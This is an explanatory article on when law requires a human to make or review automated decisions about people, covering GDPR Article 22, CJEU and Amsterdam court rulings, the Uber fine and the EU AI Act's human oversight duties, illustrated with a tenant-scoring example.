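# When AI decisions need a human decision-maker: legal requirements, the liability alternative, and how to choose by sector

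## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

A human is in the loop of an automated system when no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. Banks, hospitals, public offices and landlords use software, much of it now built on artificial intelligence (AI), to make or prepare decisions about people, and many laws require a person to have some part in those decisions. One law may require a person's approval before anything happens, while another requires only that somebody can stop the system. A legislature can also let the system run and give the people it harms the right to claim compensation. Anyone judging whether a decision needs a human, or whether the human already involved is enough, must first distinguish these arrangements.

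Suppose a letting agency uses software to score tenancy applications on income, credit record and references, and refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. If a clerk reviews and approves each refusal before the letter goes out, the agency has a human in the loop. If the program sends the refusals itself while a supervisor monitors them and can hold one back or stop the whole run, the agency has a human on the loop. If nobody reviews or monitors individual cases before the letters go out, the human is out of the loop. This is true even if someone chose the cut-off, an auditor samples files every quarter and staff handle complaints, because none of them looked at the applicant's case before the agency refused her.

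Definitions vary, and the looser ones can mislead. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision. An agency meets that definition if its clerk could step in on each file, even if she never does. The guide also lists "human in command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains as people determining how the system works at a high level. The director who sets the cut-off score is in command in this sense, but she is still out of the loop for any single applicant.

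A human on the loop can end up effectively out of it without anyone changing the system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. In a later briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some of these weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The letting agency's supervisor is in the same position if her screen shows six hundred refusals an hour, which leaves her six seconds for each. The opposite problem is boredom. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

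The clerk's position also has a gap, because she approves refusals but acceptances go out without her. There is only one flat, so when the program accepts one applicant, it has in effect turned away the rest. By the time their refusals reach the clerk, she has nothing left to decide.

### The stages of a decision

The decision in the example involves several steps. Someone or something gathers the data, recommends an outcome, makes the decision, carries it out and, if the applicant protests, hears an appeal. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a similar list of steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer could then choose how far to automate each one. Lawyers added the appeal, which is not in that model.

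Suppose that three agencies staff the chain as follows.

| Stage | Clerk approves each refusal | Supervisor can halt the system | Refusals go out unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Program | Program | Staff telephone former landlords and type in the answers |
| Recommending | Program | Program | Program |
| Deciding | Clerk | Program, unless the supervisor steps in | Program |
| Executing | Program sends the letter | Program sends the letter, unless the supervisor halts it | Program sends the letter |
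| Hearing an appeal | Nobody | Nobody | A manager rereads the file |

The agency that sends refusals out unreviewed has people working at two stages, more than either of the other agencies. It can truthfully tell a refused applicant that humans handle its applications, even though no human decided hers. She therefore learns very little from hearing that a human is involved unless the agency names the stage. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, similarly criticizes the phrase "in the loop" because many people who use it never define which loop they mean. The guide uses a separate term, "after the loop", for human input that consists of review once the system has acted, which describes the manager who rereads files.

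The hardest distinction to draw in the table is between recommending and deciding. A paper on aviation automation by MITRE, an American research organisation, separates decision support, where the system suggests and the human decides and acts, from a consensual mode, where the system decides and acts and the human concurs. The clerk could be working in either mode with the same screen and button. The difference is whether she forms a view of the applicant before she presses the button, which an organisation chart will not show.

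### Levels of automation

The habit of grading human involvement comes from control engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators in a technical report of 188 pages for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wanted to know how an operator's work changes with the degree of automation, and their scale of ten levels became the usual reference. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) gives it in a version adapted from the restatement by Parasuraman and colleagues:

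1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It informs the human only if asked.
9. It informs the human only if it decides to.
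10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The letting clerk is at level five and the supervisor is near level six. Unreviewed refusals are at level seven or above, depending on whom the program notifies. The step from five to six makes a large practical difference because it reverses what happens when the person does nothing. No refusals go out if the clerk goes home early, but all of them go out if the supervisor does.

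Level three deserves more suspicion than its low place on the scale suggests. If the program cuts eighty applications for a flat to a shortlist of five and a staff member chooses among them, a human decides who gets the flat, but the program alone has rejected the other seventy-five applicants.

A one-dimensional scale cannot show this. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a related objection, calling the levels "mind-limiting" because they imply that full automation is the goal. Even Sheridan, whom the paper quotes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. The objection is a good reason not to treat the levels as steps to be climbed, but they are still useful for distinguishing an approval from a veto.

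### The law before the GDPR

France's data protection law of 1978 grew out of a scandal that began when a news report revealed a government plan to link all its data on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule on automated decisions from this law. The government's 1976 draft prohibited fully automated decisions only in the courts and the public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies. The parliamentary report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States. Its drafters conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but feared that automated decisions would lose their humane character and that people would avoid responsibility by deferring to the computer. Djeffal observes that they were legislating more for a distant scenario than for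 systems in use.

The final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, a court decision that involves a judgment on human conduct may not have as its basis (*fondement*) automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision may not have such processing as its sole basis (*seul fondement*). A landlord could therefore use a profile if something else also supported the decision, but a judge had to leave it aside. Article 3 dealt with challenges to decisions by giving everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

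Few countries followed. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, had no such rule, but the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 obliged every member state to adopt one. According to Djeffal, the European Commission first proposed a general prohibition, like France's, and the European Parliament added exceptions. The Commission gave two reasons for the rule. In 1990 it objected to institutions judging a person by a "data shadow", which would leave the person no influence on the outcome. In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This was an early description of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong.

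The result was Article 15. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects for them or significantly affects them, if the decision rests "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) pointed out that a strict reading of "solely" would leave the rule with nothing to cover, because humans write the programs and so no decision is ever wholly automatic. He proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if no person exercises any real influence on its outcome. A refusal that carries the clerk's name would still count as solely automated if neither she nor anyone else actively assessed it. For Bygrave, calling the score "advice" would not let the agency escape the rule if the score binds the agency to some degree, so that the agency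 is likely to act on it.

On his reading, the quality of the review matters, whereas under the French text it mattered only whether the profile was the sole basis for the decision. His reading anticipates what lawyers now call meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive, keeps the word "solely".

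### Review before harm and compensation after it

A duty to involve a person before harm occurs is different from a duty to pay for the harm afterwards, though people often confuse the two when arguing about AI. Suppose the law requires a clerk to review every refusal before an agency sends it. The agency breaks that law as soon as it sends an unreviewed refusal, even a correct one that the clerk would have approved. Now suppose the law instead makes the agency liable for harm. The agency then owes compensation for that refusal only if it was wrong and the applicant lost something by it. If liability is strict, the agency must pay whether or not it was at fault, so a clerk's careful review is no defence. If liability depends on fault, the agency may rely on that review in court.

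Review costs money on every case, including the great majority in which the program was right, and it prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the error. Compensation costs money only when something goes wrong, and it leaves the agency free to choose its precautions, which may include a clerk. But compensation works only if the applicant finds out that the refusal was wrong, can prove it, and faces a company with the means to pay. It is also better suited to financial losses, such as a lost deposit, than to deaths, which money cannot undo.

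A legislature can combine legal requirements with liability. Under Article 16 of the French law, a private operator had to declare its system to the new data protection commission and could start once it had the receipt. The receipt did not relieve the operator of any of its responsibilities. The 1995 Directive paired Article 15 with a compensation rule in Article 23, which Bygrave thought likely to cover immaterial damage as well as material loss.

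Some rights to human review apply too late to count as prior review. Bygrave noted that a member state could satisfy Article 15 by letting people object, so that automated decisions went ahead whenever nobody did. Someone who objected successfully was owed a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, but the organisation did not have to change them. By then, a rental applicant may have lost the home to another tenant. Whether a statutory right to human review counts as prior review depends on when the person comes in and whether the decision waits for them.

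Even where review comes first, the duty can be weak or strong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* reports a classification by Green (2022) of policies that restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. For the agency, the first might be a ban on refusals by the program alone, which it could obey with a clerk who signs everything. The second might be a rule that the clerk is free to depart from the score, and the third a rule that she must examine the file.

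AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little prompting, make the choice between review and liability harder to put off. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) noted that agents need less supervision than chatbots, and that it was still unsettled who the humans are and where they fit in. A scoring program produces one result per applicant, which a clerk can review. An agent told to fill an empty flat might write the advertisement, answer enquiries, choose whom to invite, check references and draft the lease over several days, and many of those steps involve decisions that affect people. Having a person approve every step would leave the agency with little saving from the agent, but if a person approves only the lease, no human has considered the people who were never invited. A supervisor who watches the whole run has the job that the National Research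 Council described in 1983. The longer the task, the more tempting it becomes to drop the approvals and settle in advance who will be liable, as Argentina's government has proposed for companies that run on AI.

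## The right to human review under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR is the EU's general rule on decisions that software makes about people without a human. It has applied in every member state since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The second paragraph lists three exceptions, and the third sets out safeguards for people whose cases fall under an exception. Anyone checking a decision against the article can ask five questions in order:

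1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision solely automated?
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?
4. Does a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent permit it?
5. Which safeguards must the organisation provide?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the organisation must either give a person a real part in the decision before it takes effect or stop making the decision.

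### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". This matters most when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, because each can say that the other decided. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on such a case in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing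 the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that the agency's credit score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU read "decision" broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, under which a decision may include a measure, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It also feared a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had worked out the score.

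Suppose the letting agency from the earlier example buys its scores from a tenant-screening company and refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the screening company makes a solely automated decision when it produces the score, even if a clerk at the agency later signs the refusals.

The judgment leaves two uncertainties. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of five cannot tell whether Article 22 covers the score. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when an organisation calculates scores for its own staff to use. The court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, whereas an organisation that holds both the score and the applicant's file can explain both.

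### When human involvement is enough

Regulators now look for real human influence on the decision, much as Bygrave proposed for the older Directive. The Article 29 Working Party, the pre-GDPR forum of national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in May 2018. According to the summary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, and organisations should record in their written risk assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage.

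The Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested a company's reviewers against this standard on 4 April 2023, when it gave three rulings on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two employees in a risk team then made the final decision under protocols that told them to examine other facts as well. Both employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the lower-court proceedings.

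Three of the four drivers won on this point. Uber had not explained what its employees contributed to those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the manual investigation was much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver lost because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

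The outcome depended on evidence. An employer with conscientious reviewers but no records could lose, just like one whose reviewers approve every case without examining it. BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to state their view before the organisation decides. That goes further than the text of Article 22, which grants the right to be heard only when an organisation relies on an exception. An interview is strong evidence that a human took part, but a reviewer who studies the whole file and can explain her conclusion should also meet the guidelines' test.

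The Dutch data protection authority is preparing more detailed guidance. It issued a draft on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and another on the right to an explanation in April 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The 2025 draft covers the reviewer's formal powers as well as working conditions such as time pressure and screen design.

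The letting clerk therefore needs to be able to accept an applicant below the cut-off, and to have the references and income records in front of her when she decides. A log of a thousand approvals without any changes would look bad for the agency. But a very accurate program could produce the same log, so brief notes on individual files are better evidence than a count of how often she overruled the score.

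### Legal or similarly significant effects

Closing a driver's account easily meets this condition because it ends the driver's contract with Uber, which is a legal effect, and cuts off their income from the platform. The Amsterdam court went further in the other rulings and treated automated ride allocation, fare calculation and fraud scores as decisions within Article 22. A single ride is worth little, but a system that allocates all of a driver's rides largely determines what they earn.

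The right to human review can also apply to temporary measures. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began after a human rights association took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

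Uber disputes much of this. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and the Board's notice of 8 October 2026 recorded no final court decision.

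If the authority's view is upheld on appeal, an organisation that lets software suspend an account cannot satisfy Article 22 just by having a person approve the final closure. It would have to answer the five questions separately for the suspension.

### The three exceptions

An organisation may make a solely automated decision if doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so the exception fails if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same result. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically. A letting agency with eighty applicants for a flat would struggle to make that argument, because a clerk can read eighty files in a day or two.

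An EU or national law may also authorise the decision, if that law contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. In SCHUFA, the only law that might have authorised the scoring was a section of Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that such a law cannot lower the GDPR's other standards. Without a valid law or another exception, the scoring would be unlawful.

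Explicit consent is the remaining exception. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and it is doubtful that an applicant's consent is if they cannot get the flat without automated scoring.

An organisation may base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, it must protect the person's rights. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children. Separate rules, such as those on consumer credit, can impose further duties.

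### Safeguards after the decision

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU said in SCHUFA that these include the same three rights.

These rights apply after the decision, unlike the human involvement discussed above. If a person meaningfully reviews the case before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Under an exception to Article 22, the program may decide and act at once, and a person reviews the case only if someone asks. The GDPR normally gives the organisation up to a month to respond to such a request, which may be too late for a refused tenant.

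Someone refused by a program also needs to know why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her too poor a risk. An Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had not given her the meaningful information about the logic behind the score that Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied even suggested that her credit standing was very good. When she tried to enforce the Austrian ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough, and the dispute went back to court.

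The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Starting from Article 22, it reasoned that people cannot usefully state their view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because a lay person could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A rental applicant, for example, might be told that the program would have accepted her with €200 more monthly income, or with one more year at her previous address.

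Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The GDPR does not allow a national rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The Amsterdam court had reached a similar result two years earlier, when London drivers asked Uber and Ola about their algorithms. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of those factors at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

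The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš points out that the Austrian authority had taken a broader view in 2020, and that people also have an interest in an explanation when a human decides with crucial help from an algorithm. On the court's narrower reading, if an agency gives its clerk a meaningful role in the decision, this provision no longer requires it to explain the score or how the program influenced the clerk.

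### A prohibition or a right to be invoked

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or only allows people to object to them. Suppose an agency's program sends a thousand refusals and three applicants complain. The agency can let the other 997 refusals stand if people must invoke the right, but a prohibition makes all thousand unlawful unless an exception applies.

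The argument that Article 22 is a right people must invoke, rather than a ban, rests mainly on its wording. It says that a person "shall have the right", and it is in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. The EU's directive on data processing by the police, adopted together with the GDPR, requires member states to *prohibit* comparable decisions, which suggests that the legislature would have used similar wording in Article 22 if it had wanted a ban. The 1995 Directive also allowed countries merely to let people object to such decisions.

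Those who read Article 22(1) as a prohibition argue that the exceptions would make little sense otherwise. Recital 71 says that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are not allowed in others. And if Article 22(1) only let people object and ask for a human, people covered by an exception would have almost the same protection under Article 22(3) as everyone else. The Working Party adopted the prohibition reading in its guidelines.

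In SCHUFA, the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and said that a breach does not depend on an individual invoking it. This statement is in the court's reasoning rather than its formal answer to the Wiesbaden court, but the judgment later repeats that scoring of this kind is prohibited unless an exception applies. An organisation would be unwise to assume that Article 22 applies only when someone invokes it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, interprets the judgment in the same way, and the Dutch authority fined Uber for breaching a prohibition. The United Kingdom has since replaced its own version of the article.

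### The Commission's proposed rewording

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would drop the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Instead, it would permit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in the three existing cases. An organisation could use the contract exception even if a human could make the same decision. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain.

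The proposal has no legal force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and either can insist on changes. Until an amendment enters into force, organisations must apply the existing article and the case law described above.

The Commission mainly argues that a closed list of permitted cases would provide legal certainty. The list would settle whether people must invoke the article, and it would fit the CJEU's reading in SCHUFA. The change to the contract exception addresses the problem with reading "necessary" very strictly. A human could make almost any decision given enough time, so under that reading the exception would hardly ever apply. The proposal's preamble would also require an organisation to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

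However, the existing test encourages organisations to keep people involved, because they must explain why human review would not work. The proposal would remove that incentive for contracts, which cover much of what matters to people economically, including loans, tenancies and jobs. People would then have to rely on their rights to obtain human intervention and contest decisions, which help only those who know about them and act in time. Removing the word "right" could also weaken the article's standing in later disputes, although a ban enforced by regulators may protect people better than a right few of them use.

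The contract clause is the more important of the two changes. At present, the letting agency would have to show why its clerk cannot read eighty applications. Under the proposal, it could argue that choosing a tenant is necessary for the tenancy contract, let the program send every refusal, and have the clerk deal only with applicants who complain.

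## The human oversight duties of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires a system to be designed for human oversight before it goes on sale. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a refused tenant a right against the organisation that refused her, whereas the AI Act gives her no right to human involvement and instead puts duties on two organisations. The provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign people who are able to oversee it. In the letting example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

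An authority can find a breach of these duties before the system has refused anybody. A refused applicant who suspects that nobody oversees the system can complain to the authority, but under these duties she cannot demand that a person review her file. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are the uses and product classes that the Act regulates most strictly without banning them. As of December 2026, the duties do not yet bind anyone because the EU postponed them in July.

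### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act require a third-party check. Other systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists those uses in eight areas.

| Area | Uses covered |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
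| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admitting students, evaluating their work, choosing their level of education, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance |
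| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls and patients |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may offend or become a victim, lie detection, evaluating evidence, profiling in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection, assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining visa, residence and asylum applications, identifying people |
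| Justice and democracy | Helping courts to research and apply the law, influencing elections or voting behaviour |

Annex III has no separate entry for housing. A program that scores tenants on income and credit record probably falls under the creditworthiness entry, since recital 58 names housing among the services to which a credit score can control access. A program that ranks tenants only by their former landlords' references probably does not, even though a refusal hurts the applicant just as much, because Annex III classifies systems by what they are for. The GDPR's test is how seriously a decision affects the person.

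The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, treat human involvement as irrelevant to high-risk status because it does not change the system's purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary for businesses. An agency whose clerk meaningfully reviews every refusal therefore escapes Article 22 of the GDPR but not the AI Act. The draft also treats linked systems, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An agency could not avoid the Act by having one program check incomes, another read references and a third add up the points. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation.

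Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task, which recital 53 illustrates:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the tone of a letter;
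- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing their data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as their reliability or finances. The provider of a tenant-scoring system therefore cannot use it, but the provider of a program that only translates foreign payslips probably can. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

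### What Article 14 requires of the system

The Omnibus did not change Article 14, the main provision on oversight. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

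The third paragraph requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a tenant-scoring program might make it hold every refusal for an hour before sending it, and instruct the agency in the manual to have someone read the files of applicants close to the cut-off.

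The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

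For the letting clerk, this could mean a note that the program is unreliable for self-employed applicants, a display of what lowered each score, and a way to accept an applicant below the cut-off without calling the software company. Her program can be stopped safely at any time, but a surgical robot must first reach a position where stopping harms nobody. The point on automation bias is the weakest of the five because overseers need only be able to stay aware of the tendency. A warning on the screen might satisfy it even if the clerk still approves just as many wrong refusals.

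Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Its reference to reversing outputs implies that some take effect before anyone approves them. Article 14(5) adds a duty to confirm biometric identifications before acting on them, which would be unnecessary if the article already required approval everywhere. A human on the loop can therefore be enough. But it is doubtful that the supervisor who has six seconds for each refusal would meet the requirement, because a stop button alone hardly makes her oversight effective. Where a mistake does lasting harm within moments, prior approval may be the only measure in proportion to the risk. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR unchanged, so a program that meets Article 14 with a supervisor may still need a human in the loop under Article 22 of the GDPR.

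### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. If a stadium compares faces at the gate with a list of banned supporters, its stewards may not turn anyone away because of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks that the user is who she claims to be.

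Under Recital 73, the two people may work for different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their checks can be sufficient. The second check helps only if it is independent. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five and they judge separately, both will confirm only one in twenty-five, but if the second reviewer follows the first, the figure stays at one in five. The rule also makes it more likely that a correct match will be rejected, since either reviewer can reject it by mistake.

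The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. One reason for the exception is that a border post may have only one officer on the night shift, and so nobody to make the second check. However, a false match at a border or in a criminal investigation can deprive someone of their liberty, which is a more serious harm than wrongly excluding a supporter from a game. The Act still forbids the police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on such a match.

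### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people about the system's use.

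The deployer is otherwise free to organise its staff as it chooses. If the agency gives a well-designed program to a temporary worker who may not override it, the agency is in breach and the software company is not. If a trained clerk with full authority sees only a score, the software company is probably at fault. Either could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

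Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies and of private companies that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. If the tenant score counts as a creditworthiness assessment, even a small letting agency must comply. The deployer must describe how it will use the system and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authority of the results. The Omnibus lets the deployer refer to parts of its GDPR risk assessment instead of repeating them.

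Article 86 does give the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she still cannot demand a new decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the agency would have to explain how the score influenced its clerk even if the clerk had a meaningful role in the decision.

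### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus on AI is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It is separate from the proposed rewording of Article 22 of the GDPR. The new dates are as follows.

| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older systems intended for public authorities |

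The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The dates apply even if the standards are not ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

These duties do not apply to a system put on the market before the relevant start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of its tenant program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting Article 14. The importance of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies often retrain and update AI programs, so if retraining counts, few systems will stay exempt for long.

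The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then.

The Omnibus left Articles 26 and 86 unchanged, but other amendments affect oversight indirectly. Providers and deployers now need only support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they know enough, although Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have training. By August 2027 the Commission must specify products for which existing EU law protects people at least as well as the Act, and it may limit Article 14 for these products. Machinery leaves the Act's ordinary regime altogether,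 and the Commission must write the equivalent of Article 14 into the machinery rules by August 2028. It has no such instruction for Article 26, so an employer using an AI-controlled machine may have no duty under either law to assign a competent overseer, unless the machine's use is also on the Annex III list.

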